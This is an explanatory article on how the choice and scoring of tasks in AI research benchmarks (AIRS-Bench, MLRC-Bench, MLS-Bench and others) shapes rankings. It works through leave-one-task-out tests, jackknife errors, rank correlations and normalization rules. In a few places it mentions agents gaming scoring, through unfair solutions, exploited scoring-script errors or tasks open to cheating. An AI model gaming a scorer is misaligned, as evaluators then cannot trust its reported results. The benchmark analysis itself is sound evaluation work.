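# How the choice of tasks affects conclusions about AI research ability

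## What is concluded from these benchmarks, and from how few tasks?

Benchmarks of AI research ability measure how well AI systems do the work of machine learning researchers and engineers, such as writing training code, running experiments and improving on a known method. Each benchmark is a fixed list of tasks, each with a scoring rule. Evaluators run several AI systems on the tasks and combine each system's scores into one number. They use these numbers to judge which system is better at research, how the systems compare with people, and how fast AI is improving.

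Conclusions from these benchmarks can affect safety decisions and forecasts of AI progress. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MLE-bench* that their benchmark of machine learning competitions be used in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies' written rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and that there is little evidence on whether they can. The main suites hold between 7 and 140 tasks, few enough that a conclusion may depend on which tasks the curators chose.

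### One task, one run, one agent

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 20 tasks built from published machine learning papers. In one task, the agent predicts how closely related the two sentences are in each pair from SICK, a collection of English sentence pairs. It receives a written description of the problem, training pairs with their correct scores, test pairs without them, and the code of the scoring script. It then has 24 hours on one H-200, a data-centre GPU used to train AI models, to write code, train a model, fix errors and submit its predictions. The script compares the order of the predicted scores with the order of the correct ones and gives 1 for a perfect match. The best published result, which the agent is not shown, was 0.854. In at least one run, an agent scored 0.89 by fine-tuning two existing language models, taking similarity scores from another,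 and learning how much weight to give each.

An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working. Lupidi and colleagues tried three scaffolds. One-Shot allows a single attempt at a solution, ReAct follows one line of reasoning and experiment, and Greedy grows a tree of candidate programs. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 0.06 with One-Shot to 0.18 with ReAct and 0.31 with Greedy, on a scale where 0 is the worst result observed and 1 is the published human result. Such a benchmark therefore ranks agents, and its ranking may not hold for the models alone.

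A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The same agent can do well on one run and fail to submit anything on the next, so Lupidi and colleagues launched at least ten runs of each task.

### How many tasks, and why so few

Other suites define a task differently. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research-engineering problems that human experts also attempted. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions from machine learning and related conferences. MLGym has 13 problems from supervised learning, reinforcement learning and algorithmic reasoning, and in PaperBench the agent tries to replicate 20 conference papers. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests.

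*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 48 tasks. In nearly all of them, the agent gets a paper's published code with the main contribution deleted and has to write something better. The tasks extend well beyond machine learning, to databases, security and robotics. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in which the agent tries to improve one component of a machine learning system, such as an optimizer.

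| Suite | Tasks | What the agent's result is measured against | One task's share of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | Human experts under time limits | 14.3% |
| MLRC-Bench | 7 | Top human competitor | 14.3% |
| MLGym | 13 | Baseline solutions | 7.7% |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | Best published result | 5.0% |
| PaperBench | 20 | A grading rubric for each paper | 5.0% |
| FrontierCS 2 | 48 | The paper's own code | 2.1% |
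| MLE-bench | 75 | Medal thresholds on Kaggle leaderboards | 1.3% |
| MLS-Bench | 140 | Best human method that the curators could reproduce | 0.7% |

The counts for RE-Bench, MLGym and PaperBench come from a comparison that Lupidi and colleagues published alongside AIRS-Bench. Their comparison lists PaperBench by its 8,316 rubric entries, but those entries grade only 20 papers. An agent that cannot get a paper's method to run is likely to fail many entries at once, so the number of independent results is closer to 20 than to 8,316.

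Benchmarks have few tasks because they are expensive to run. One pass through all 140 tasks of MLS-Bench takes 704.7 hours on an H100 GPU, and Lyu and colleagues ran only five models on the full suite. They ran ten more on a 30-task subset that takes 99.2 hours. A pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, since each of the 75 competitions has a 24-hour limit, and Chan and colleagues made at least three passes in most experiments. Their best agent also read 127.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each pass, which adds to the cost. On AIRS-Bench, 14 agents each made ten 24-hour runs on each of 20 tasks, which comes to 67,200 GPU-hours if every run uses its full time.

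Limited human time also keeps the number of tasks small. Lupidi and colleagues created about 100 tasks and kept 20 to make the benchmark tractable and accurate, and they write that the need for human checking prevents expansion at scale. Lyu and colleagues included a task only after every human method in it had reproduced its published performance. Kirgis and colleagues used no automatic scoring. They gave agents six days and $3,000 of model access to answer the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors graded the result. The study could cover only two cases because each needed an expert for days, and the agents' work was rejected in both.

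A fixed budget also forces a choice between more tasks and more runs of each task. Mang and colleagues ran every agent once on each of 48 tasks, whereas AIRS-Bench used ten or more runs for each of 20 tasks.

### Four kinds of conclusion

Evaluators use these suites to draw conclusions about how well agents score, how they rank against each other, how they compare with humans, and how their performance changes over time. A different set of tasks can change any one of these conclusions without changing the others.

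A score level is a claim such as "this agent passes 58% of the tasks", which Mang and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of their 12 agents. Score levels depend on how hard the tasks are. AIDE is a scaffold for Kaggle competitions, and the company behind it claimed that it beat more than half of human competitors. Chan and colleagues found that the models available when AIDE appeared would beat the median competitor in only about 10% of MLE-bench's competitions, which also come from Kaggle. They took the gap as evidence that their selection was harder.

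Harder tasks may lower every agent's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is most likely to change where agents' scores are close. The top two agents in AIRS-Bench averaged 0.402 and 0.400, so a gain of about 0.04 by the runner-up on one of the 20 tasks would have tied them. FrontierCS 2 has 48 tasks, and no agent passed any of 16 of them, so at most 32 tasks account for all the differences in pass rate. Mang and colleagues also placed the agents on a fitted capability scale and estimated its uncertainty by resampling the tasks. The resulting intervals separate only agents that are far apart on the scale.

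Each task in a comparison with humans includes a human result to beat, and these results vary in strength. On 4 of the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench, at least one agent run beat the published result. Two of those four use the SICK sentence pairs, so allowing only one task per data set would have left at most three successes. On one of the two, the human result was 90.5% accuracy, from fine-tuning a single standard model, and the agent reached 93.1% by combining two models. This improves on the published result, but it is weak evidence of what a person would achieve when trying to get the highest possible score on that data set.

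Measuring change over time requires the same tasks, or equivalent ones, at both dates. Zhang and colleagues plan to add new competitions to MLRC-Bench and retire old ones once model performance saturates. This keeps the benchmark hard, but scores from different years may then come from different tasks. Keeping the same tasks also causes problems, because a task that every agent already solves cannot show further progress. Chan and colleagues warn that older competitions may get easier as methods improve, since agents can use techniques that the original contestants did not have.

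### This list, or this kind of work

Each of these conclusions can be about the listed tasks or about the kind of work they sample. In 2024, Chan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE won a medal in 16.9% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, which is a claim about those particular competitions. They also made a much broader claim, that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench can likely carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks.

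*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed list of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the kind of work those tasks represent. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from repeated runs giving different results, while generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the tasks are a sample, and another sample would have given another score.

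The difference is easy to put into a formula. Let *n* be the number of tasks and *r* the number of runs on each. Let *W* be the variance between runs of the same task, and *B* the variance between tasks in the agent's long-run average. The variance of the agent's mean score is then

- for the list: *W* / (*n* × *r*)
- for the kind of work: *B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *r*)

In an invented but plausible example, a benchmark has 20 tasks with ten runs of each, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs and 0.3 between tasks. The standard error of the average score is about 0.014 as an estimate of performance on those 20 tasks. It is 0.069, nearly five times as large, as an estimate of performance on the kind of work they represent. With a hundred runs of each task, the first error falls to 0.004 but the second only to 0.067, because more runs don't reduce the error that comes from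 having few tasks.

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, none of which tests AI research. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can then conclude that one model did better on the benchmark, but not yet that it is better at that kind of question.

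The formula for the kind of work assumes that the tasks were drawn from it at random, but no suite in the table was built that way. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 Kaggle competitions, screened 586 by hand and dropped some, including those whose grading they could not replicate. Zhang and colleagues observe that six of RE-Bench's seven tasks concern language modeling. Kirgis and colleagues argue that automatic scoring limits a benchmark to work whose success can be reduced to metrics fixed in advance, which leaves out choosing hypotheses and recognizing that an approach has failed. The wider interval accounts for chance variation among similar tasks, but not for kinds of work that the curators left out.

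### Measuring how far two orders agree

To test whether a ranking of agents depends on the tasks, an evaluator can rank the same agents on two sets of tasks and compare the results. A rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings, through about 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for exact opposites. The two common versions are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, and the SICK task uses Spearman's rho to compare predicted scores with correct ones.

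Suppose a full suite of tasks ranks five agents A, B, C, D, E, and a shorter list of tasks ranks them B, C, A, D, E. Of the ten pairs of agents, the two rankings order eight the same way and two differently (A and B, and A and C). Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each agent moves in rank. With *d* for the change in an agent's rank and *n* now for the number of agents, and with no ties, it is 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)). Here A moves two places and B and C one each, so the squares sum to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. If the shorter list had instead given B, A, C, E, D, two pairs would still disagree and tau would still be 0.6, but rho would be 0.8 because no agent would have moved more than one place. Squaring the distances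 makes rho more sensitive than tau to a large drop by one agent.

Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, (tau + 1) / 2 is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order. A tau of 0.8 means the lists agree on 90% of pairs, and a tau of 0.6 means they agree on 80%. Unrelated rankings agree on about half of all pairs by chance, so 75% agreement gives a tau of only 0.5.

Neither number measures changes in score level. Lyu and colleagues scored five models on their first test result and again on their final submission, after more attempts. Every model's average rose, by 6.7 to 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, but the order did not change, so tau is 1.

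A high tau also does not guarantee that two rankings have the same leader, because tau counts a reversal at the top the same as one at the bottom. FrontierCS 2 has 12 agents, which form 66 pairs. If the leader on one list drops to seventh on another and the rest keep their order, only six pairs reverse and tau is still 0.82.

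## What changes when a single task is removed?

A rank correlation compares rankings from two lists of tasks, but most suites come with only one. An evaluator can produce another ranking by removing one task and recalculating every agent's average from the rest. Leave-one-task-out repeats this for each task, so a suite of seven tasks gives seven recalculated rankings. It needs no new runs, only each agent's score on each task.

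### An invented suite of seven tasks

Suppose two agents attempt seven tasks, each scored on a scale where 0 is a baseline solution and 1 is a human result. An agent that improves on the human result scores above 1.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Gap (A − B) | Average gap without this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
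| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | −0.18 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | |

Agent A has a higher average score than agent B, 0.70 against 0.60, although B did better on six of the seven tasks. Without task 7, A's average falls to 0.40 and B's to 0.58, so B leads. Removing any other task increases A's lead, because B did better on each of those six.

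Task 7 may still be a good task. A may have found a much better method than the human one, in which case 2.5 is the most interesting score in the table, or it may have exploited an error in the scoring script. The evaluator has to read what the agent did on that run to find out.

### How far one task can move an average

Let *n* be the number of tasks, *D* the average gap between two agents, and *d* the gap on the task that the evaluator removes. The gaps on all the tasks add up to *n* × *D*, so

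- the average gap without the task is (*n* × *D* − *d*) / (*n* − 1)
- the change in the average gap is (*D* − *d*) / (*n* − 1)

Removing task 7 changes the mean gap by (0.10 − 1.8) / 6 = −0.28, from 0.10 to −0.18. Removing a task reverses the lead whenever the leader's gap on that task, *d*, is larger than its total margin over all the tasks, *n* × *D*. Here the gap on task 7 is 1.8 and the total margin is 0.70.

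If every task is scored as a pass or a fail, two agents' scores on a task can differ by at most 1, so a lead of more than 1/*n* in average score survives the removal of any one of *n* tasks. This threshold is 14.3 percentage points for a suite of seven tasks and 1.3 points for a suite of 75. Smaller leads may not survive. On AIRS-Bench, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a total of only about 0.04 across all tasks, so removing any task on which it led by more than 0.04 would reverse their order.

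Scales with no upper or lower limit, such as the one used for *AIRS-Bench* scores, give no such protection. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on a newer research agent, lists the agent's results on each AIRS-Bench task. On a task that asks what a pronoun refers to, at least one run got every answer right. The normalized score for a perfect result is infinite, so any average that includes this task is also infinite, whatever the other scores are. According to the paper, such scores usually come from unfair solutions.

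### The jackknife standard error

The evaluator can also use the seven recalculated gaps to estimate uncertainty, with a method called the jackknife. The evaluator averages the leave-one-out gaps, squares each gap's distance from that average, adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by (*n* − 1) / *n*, and takes the square root. In the example, the squares add up to 0.0944, so A's lead of 0.10 has a standard error of √(0.0944 × 6/7), or about 0.28. The usual 95% interval for seven tasks runs from about −0.60 to 0.80, so these tasks do not show which agent is better.

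For a plain average, the jackknife gives exactly the ordinary standard error. Each leave-one-out gap differs from the average gap by (*D* − *d*) / (*n* − 1), so the squared jackknife error is

(*n* − 1) / *n* × sum of (*D* − *d*)² / (*n* − 1)² = sum of (*d* − *D*)² / (*n* × (*n* − 1))

The right-hand side is the variance of the gaps divided by the number of tasks, which is the usual formula for the variance of a mean. The jackknife is more useful for results that have no simple formula like this, such as a position on a fitted capability scale.

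If removing one of *n* tasks reverses a lead of *D*, that task's gap is at least (*n* − 1) × *D* away from the average gap. The squared distances for all the tasks then add up to at least *n* × (*n* − 1) × *D*², which makes the standard error at least as large as the lead. A lead that one task can reverse is therefore never statistically significant. A lead that survives the removal of any one task can still be smaller than its standard error.

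### MLRC-Bench without each of its tasks

MLRC-Bench has seven tasks and a published score for every agent on each of them, so anyone can use its real data to see what changes when a task is removed. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models with MLAB, a general-purpose scaffold that alternates between reasoning and actions such as editing files and running code. They also tested GPT-4o with MLAB after giving it research ideas from either human solutions or another AI system. A score of 0 matches the baseline code, and 100 matches the top human competitor. Each score in the table is the best of eight attempts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table illustrates the method better than it shows current ability.

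| Task | Gemini-exp-1206 | GPT-4o with AI ideas | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o with human ideas | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video actions | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model merging | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Meta-learning | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
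| Rainfall | 43.1 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 11.8 | 6.2 | −18.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | −94.7 |
| Backdoor triggers | 12.9 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 39.9 |
| Average | 9.3 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | −5.2 |

Claude has the best or joint-best score on four of the seven tasks, but it comes last on average because it scored −94.7 on machine unlearning. In that task, the agent has to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. Claude's method first increased the model's error on the data to forget, then retrained it on the data to keep. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separating these phases kept the method from balancing the two aims. At least one of Claude's eight attempts beat the baseline during development, on images from a standard collection called CIFAR-10, but none did in the final test, which used photographs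 of faces.

The next table shows the averages without some of the tasks, with each agent's rank in brackets. These figures are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the MLRC-Bench paper.

| Agent | All seven tasks | Without rainfall | Without unlearning | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3 (1) | 3.7 (1) | 9.9 (1) | 3.3 (2) |
| GPT-4o with AI ideas | 7.1 (2) | 1.7 (4) | 6.3 (4) | −0.3 (7) |
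| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 (3) | 2.1 (2=) | 6.3 (5) | 1.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 (4) | −1.6 (6) | 9.3 (3) | 1.7 (3) |
| o3-mini | 4.2 (5) | 0.7 (5) | 4.3 (6) | 0.1 (6) |
| GPT-4o with human ideas | 3.5 (6) | 2.1 (2=) | 3.0 (7) | 1.1 (5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −5.2 (7) | −8.5 (7) | 9.7 (2) | 8.8 (1) |

Removing the unlearning task moves Claude from last to second and changes the order of 7 of the 21 pairs of agents, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33 with the original ranking. Removing the rainfall task moves GPT-4o from fourth to sixth. Removing any one of the other five tasks leaves all seven agents in the same order.

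Gemini stays first whichever of the seven tasks is removed, but removing unlearning cuts its total lead over Claude from 101.4 points to 1.1. Across all seven tasks, its average lead over Claude is 14.5 points with a standard error of 15.6, so staying first after every removal does not make the lead reliable.

Gemini's score is less stable than its rank. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini, the best agent, made 9.3% progress towards human performance. That figure falls to 3.7% without the rainfall task and rises to 11.0% without the meta-learning task. Every agent's best or second-best score was on rainfall. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did well there because similar solutions are easy to find online.

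Zhang and colleagues also report each agent's percentage improvement over the baseline for the same runs, without comparing it to the human result. By this measure, Claude ranks first with an average of 31.9%, and Gemini is second with 25.0%. But Claude's average includes a 247.9% improvement on the backdoor task, which asks for the hidden phrases that make a tampered model write malicious code. The baseline does little better than guessing on that task, so large percentage gains are easy. Without it, Claude's average is −4.1% and it ranks last again.

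### Few published tests

Published leave-one-task-out results for AI research suites are rare. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) reports one of the few, on 18 automated-research tasks. It gives the range of average losses when each task is dropped in turn. The analysis covers policies that choose between research ideas, not a ranking of agents.

The same paper counts how many tasks favour each policy. In one comparison, 11 of the 18 tasks were tied, four favoured one policy and three favoured the other. A sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed, if each untied task were equally likely to favour either policy. With seven untied tasks, that probability is 2 / 2⁷, or about 0.016, even when all seven favour the same policy. Adding tasks on which two agents always tie therefore doesn't make a suite any better at separating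 them.

Removing a task can change every agent's score without changing their order. *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcomes of machine learning experiments, compared six policies on 17 MLE-bench tasks with three runs each. One task supplied 17 of the 31 gold medals. Without it, the overall gold rate would fall from 10.1% to 4.9%, but every policy won two or three golds on it, so removing it would change the gap between any two policies by at most one gold. The policy Pairwise led Fusion by five golds in total, and only one of those came from this task. The other four came from at most four tasks, because 12 of the 17 tasks never produced a gold. Pairwise trailed Fusion by 4.4 points, however, when measured by average percentile on the human leaderboard.

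Tasks may differ more in difficulty than in which agents they favour. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) breaks down the variance in results from several agent benchmarks, which are not limited to AI research. Task difficulty accounts for about 33% of the variance, while particular models doing better on particular tasks accounts for at most 0.6%. This suggests that dropping one task would usually raise or lower all the models' scores together. However, another 24% of the variance is unexplained, and some of it could come from more complicated interactions between models, scaffolds and tasks. MLRC-Bench is also a clear exception, since its unlearning task affected one agent far more than the rest.

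Outside AI research, *WorkWorlds* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a test. It tests whether agents do better at office tasks when the evaluator builds the surrounding files for each task alone, rather than setting the task in a complete simulated company. All three agents did better, and the difference in pass rate stayed between 6.4 and 11.8 percentage points whichever of the eight tasks the researchers left out, so no single task produced the effect. The agents' ranking was less consistent from task to task, and on three of the eight the best agent was not the overall leader.

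Evaluators sometimes drop a task because they find a fault in it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) used 30 MLE-bench competitions and found four that were either impossible to solve or open to cheating. It reports results with repaired tasks and results with 29 tasks. Recomputing the results with each task left out in turn would let readers judge how much a fault discovered later could matter.

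### Dropping several data points

Removing one task is a small change to a suite of 75 or 140. Statisticians have studied a stricter question: how few data points can be removed to overturn a conclusion if the points are chosen for that purpose? *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) applied this test to economics. In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, removing one observation changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of the Medicaid health programme in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results in the same papers held up even with 5% or 10% of the data removed.

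Checking every possible set of points takes too long. There are more than a billion ways to remove 4 points from 400, and at one second each the analysis would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate, for each point, how much the result would move if that point counted slightly less. They sort the points by influence, remove the most influential ones together, and rerun the analysis once. If the conclusion changes in that run, a set of that size can certainly overturn it. If it doesn't, another set might still do so.

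A result can have a small standard error and still be reversed by removing a small share of the data. Suppose a study has 10,000 normally distributed measurements with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.02, so the average is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which most researchers would accept as a real effect. The measurements add up to 500. But the highest 100 average about 5.4 each and add up to about 540, so the average is negative without them. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the standard error smaller, but removing the highest 1% would still make the average negative. Broderick and colleagues do not recommend discarding such results, but they recommend more caution in applying them to somewhat different populations.

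*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to rankings of language models. Its main example is Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry uses the votes to give each language model a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one model beats the other. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Bradley–Terry gives such a loss a very low probability, so each one lowers the loser's score far more than a loss to a close rival would.

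The two versions of GPT-4 had almost the same score, and Huang and colleagues find that rankings are most fragile where scores are closest. Their result is strong evidence that the votes could not separate the top two models, but weaker evidence against the rest of the ranking. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the choice of questions and judges may explain the difference. Both examples concern preferences between chatbot answers rather than AI research, and they test the removal of individual votes rather than whole tasks.

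For a plain average over tasks, an evaluator can calculate exactly how few tasks must be removed to reverse a ranking. The evaluator sorts the tasks by the leader's advantage and removes them, largest first, until the removed gaps add up to more than the leader's total margin. In MLRC-Bench, Claude overtakes Gemini after two tasks are removed (unlearning and rainfall), GPT-4o with AI ideas after three, and o3-mini after five. Gemini's average lead over GPT-4o with AI ideas is only 2.2 points, but it is harder to reverse than its 14.5-point lead over Claude because it requires removing three of the seven tasks, a drastic change.

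*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to manipulate to move a model up the ranking. It uses two collections of question-answering tasks that do not test AI research. With a plain average, manipulating a small share of the tasks was enough. The average looked considerably more robust when adjusted for how much room the model had to improve.

### Where leave-one-task-out fails

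The jackknife gives poor estimates of a median's uncertainty. In the invented suite, the median gap between A and B is −0.2, so B leads on that measure. Removing a task changes the median gap to −0.15 or leaves it at −0.2, depending only on which side of the middle the task was. The jackknife standard error of 0.06 therefore depends on two neighbouring values and ignores how spread out the other gaps are. Adding more tasks does not fix this. Evaluators who use medians can instead draw many new task lists at random from the original, with some tasks appearing more than once. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a suite for tuning the settings of machine learning models, did this 20,000 times for its average scores and found the most uncertainty for methods whose gains came from only a few tasks.

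Similar tasks can also hide each other's influence. Suppose the invented suite gains an eighth task that is nearly a copy of task 7, with the same scores of 2.5 and 0.7. A's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.31, and A now stays ahead when any single task is removed. But if tasks 7 and 8 are both removed, B leads by 0.18. Real suites also contain similar tasks, such as the two AIRS-Bench tasks built on the SICK sentence pairs.

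Evaluators can reduce this problem by removing related tasks as a group. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), in which AI agents build their own evaluation suites, does this for 26 groups of tasks. It compares each removal with 1,000 random removals of the same number of tasks from the same field, to check whether the group matters more than a random set of that size. In the suite built by GPT-6 Astra, removing eight spreadsheet tasks lowered the score for office work by 31.94 points. Of the 96 answers to those tasks, 46 had reached the length limit before giving a final answer, so the group partly measured whether a model could finish within the limit.

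Run-to-run variation can make a task look more influential than it is. *PaperBench* (2025) reports three runs for each agent on each of its 20 papers, enough for a leave-one-task-out test. On one paper, the same agent scored 0.076, 0.304 and 0.318. If an evaluator had only the first run, removing the paper would seem to help the agent a great deal, even though the low score was partly bad luck. The MLRC-Bench table has one number per task, so readers can't tell how much of each gap would reappear in a second set of runs.

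Leaving out one task at a time also cannot show how tasks that the curators never included would affect the results. Zhang and colleagues left out competitions that judged entries qualitatively, that lacked public data or scoring code, or that newer models had largely solved. Every shortened version of MLRC-Bench has the same omissions. An eighth task would reverse a lead if the runner-up won it by more than the leader's total margin on the first seven. GPT-4o with AI ideas would have to beat Gemini by more than 15.3 points on the new task to overtake it. The gap between the best and worst agents on rainfall was 35.2 points, so one more task like that could change the leader.

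## How are results from unlike tasks put on one scale?

Averaging results across tasks only makes sense if they are in comparable units, and raw results are not. AIRS-Bench alone uses accuracy, rank correlation, average error and several other measures. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Average error has no upper limit, lower is better, and its size depends on the units of the quantity being predicted.

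Suppose agent A trains a model to 90% accuracy on one task and finishes a training job in 70 minutes on another, while agent B reaches 60% and finishes in 60 minutes. If an evaluator counts time as a negative score and averages the raw numbers, A gets (0.90 − 70) / 2 = −34.6 and B gets (0.60 − 60) / 2 = −29.7, so B leads. If the times are in hours instead, A gets −0.13 and B gets −0.20, so A leads, even though neither agent's performance has changed.

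Evaluators put results from unlike tasks on one scale by converting each raw result to a normalized score. For every task, they choose two fixed points, a lower one and a reference, and record where the agent's result falls relative to them. Suites differ in which results they use as these points and in how they space the scale between and beyond them.

### The formulas

In the formulas below, *s* is the agent's result, *L* the lower fixed point, *R* the reference and *P* a perfect result.

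The simplest rule is linear:

- (*s* − *L*) / (*R* − *L*)

RE-Bench gives 0 to the starting solution given to the agent and 1 to a reference solution. MLRC-Bench cites RE-Bench as one source of its linear rule, in which an agent's score is the percentage it closes of the gap between the baseline code and the top human competitor. The rule also works when lower is better. If the baseline's error is 2.0, the human's is 1.0 and the agent's is 1.6, the score is (−0.4) / (−1.0) = 0.4, or 40%.

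Lupidi and colleagues use a logarithmic rule for AIRS-Bench. They first convert each result to −log₁₀|*s* − *P*|, which rises by 1 whenever the distance to a perfect result shrinks tenfold. They then apply the linear formula to the converted values, which simplifies to:

- log(|*P* − *L*| / |*P* − *s*|) / log(|*P* − *L*| / |*P* − *R*|)

The reference is the best published result, and the lower point is the worst result any agent got in any run on that task. Lupidi and colleagues chose the logarithm because they consider an increase in accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 to be as significant as one from 0.9 to 0.99.

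In MLS-Bench, the worst human baseline scores 0 and the best one scores 0.5, which leaves the upper half of the scale for improvements on human methods. Lyu and colleagues use one formula for metrics with a best possible value, such as accuracy:

- ((*s* − *L*) / (*P* − *L*))^γ, where γ = log 0.5 / log((*R* − *L*) / (*P* − *L*))

The exponent γ only makes the best baseline come out at 0.5. Metrics without a best possible value get an S-shaped curve instead:

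- 2 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *L*) / λ)) − 1, where λ = (*R* − *L*) / ln 3

On this curve, an agent scores 0.5 if it improves on the worst baseline by as much as the best baseline does. Twice that improvement scores 0.80, three times scores 0.93, and no result reaches 1.

Each MLS-Bench task tests a method in at least three settings, such as different data sets. Lyu and colleagues take a weighted average of the metrics within each setting, then a geometric mean across settings, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. A method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 in three settings gets 0.23, compared with 0.35 from an ordinary average. A zero in any setting makes the task score zero.

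### One result under three rules

An agent might reach 0.80 accuracy on a classification task where the lower point is 0.50, the reference is 0.90 and a perfect result is 1.0.

- The linear rule gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.
- The AIRS-Bench rule gives log(0.50 / 0.20) / log(0.50 / 0.10) = 0.398 / 0.699 = 0.57.
- For the MLS-Bench rule, γ is log 0.5 / log(0.40 / 0.50) = 3.11, and the score is (0.30 / 0.50)^3.11 = 0.20. The reference scores 0.5 on this scale, so the agent has 0.41 of the reference's score.

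The linear rule measures gains in percentage points of accuracy, and the agent has gained 30 of the 40 percentage points between the lower point and the reference. The AIRS-Bench rule measures the factor by which the error rate falls. The agent cut the error rate from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, while the reference cut it by a factor of 5. The next table gives the scores for other levels of accuracy on the same task.

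| Agent's accuracy | Linear | AIRS-Bench | MLS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 (reference) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 1.23 | 2.43 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | infinite | 1 |

The AIRS-Bench rule always gives results below the reference a lower score than the linear rule does. It gives results above the reference a higher score, which grows without limit.

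This comparison assumes that all three rules share the lower point of 0.50, which would rarely happen. MLRC-Bench takes its lower point from the starter code, AIRS-Bench from the worst run by any agent, and MLS-Bench from the weakest of several established human methods. With a lower point of 0.70, the same accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.50 under the linear rule, 0.37 under the AIRS-Bench rule and 0.15 under the MLS-Bench rule. Scores of 0.4 from two suites therefore can't be compared, even when both are described as progress towards human performance.

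### Time or speed

The score on a training-speed task also depends on whether the evaluator records speed as a time or as a rate. Suppose the baseline takes 100 seconds, the reference takes 50 and the agent takes 25. Under the linear rule, the agent scores (100 − 25) / (100 − 50) = 1.5 if the evaluator uses seconds. If the evaluator uses speedup over the baseline, the reference is 2× and the agent is 4×, so the agent scores (4 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 3.

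Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, propose a log-ratio for such quantities:

- log(*s* / *L*) / log(*R* / *L*)

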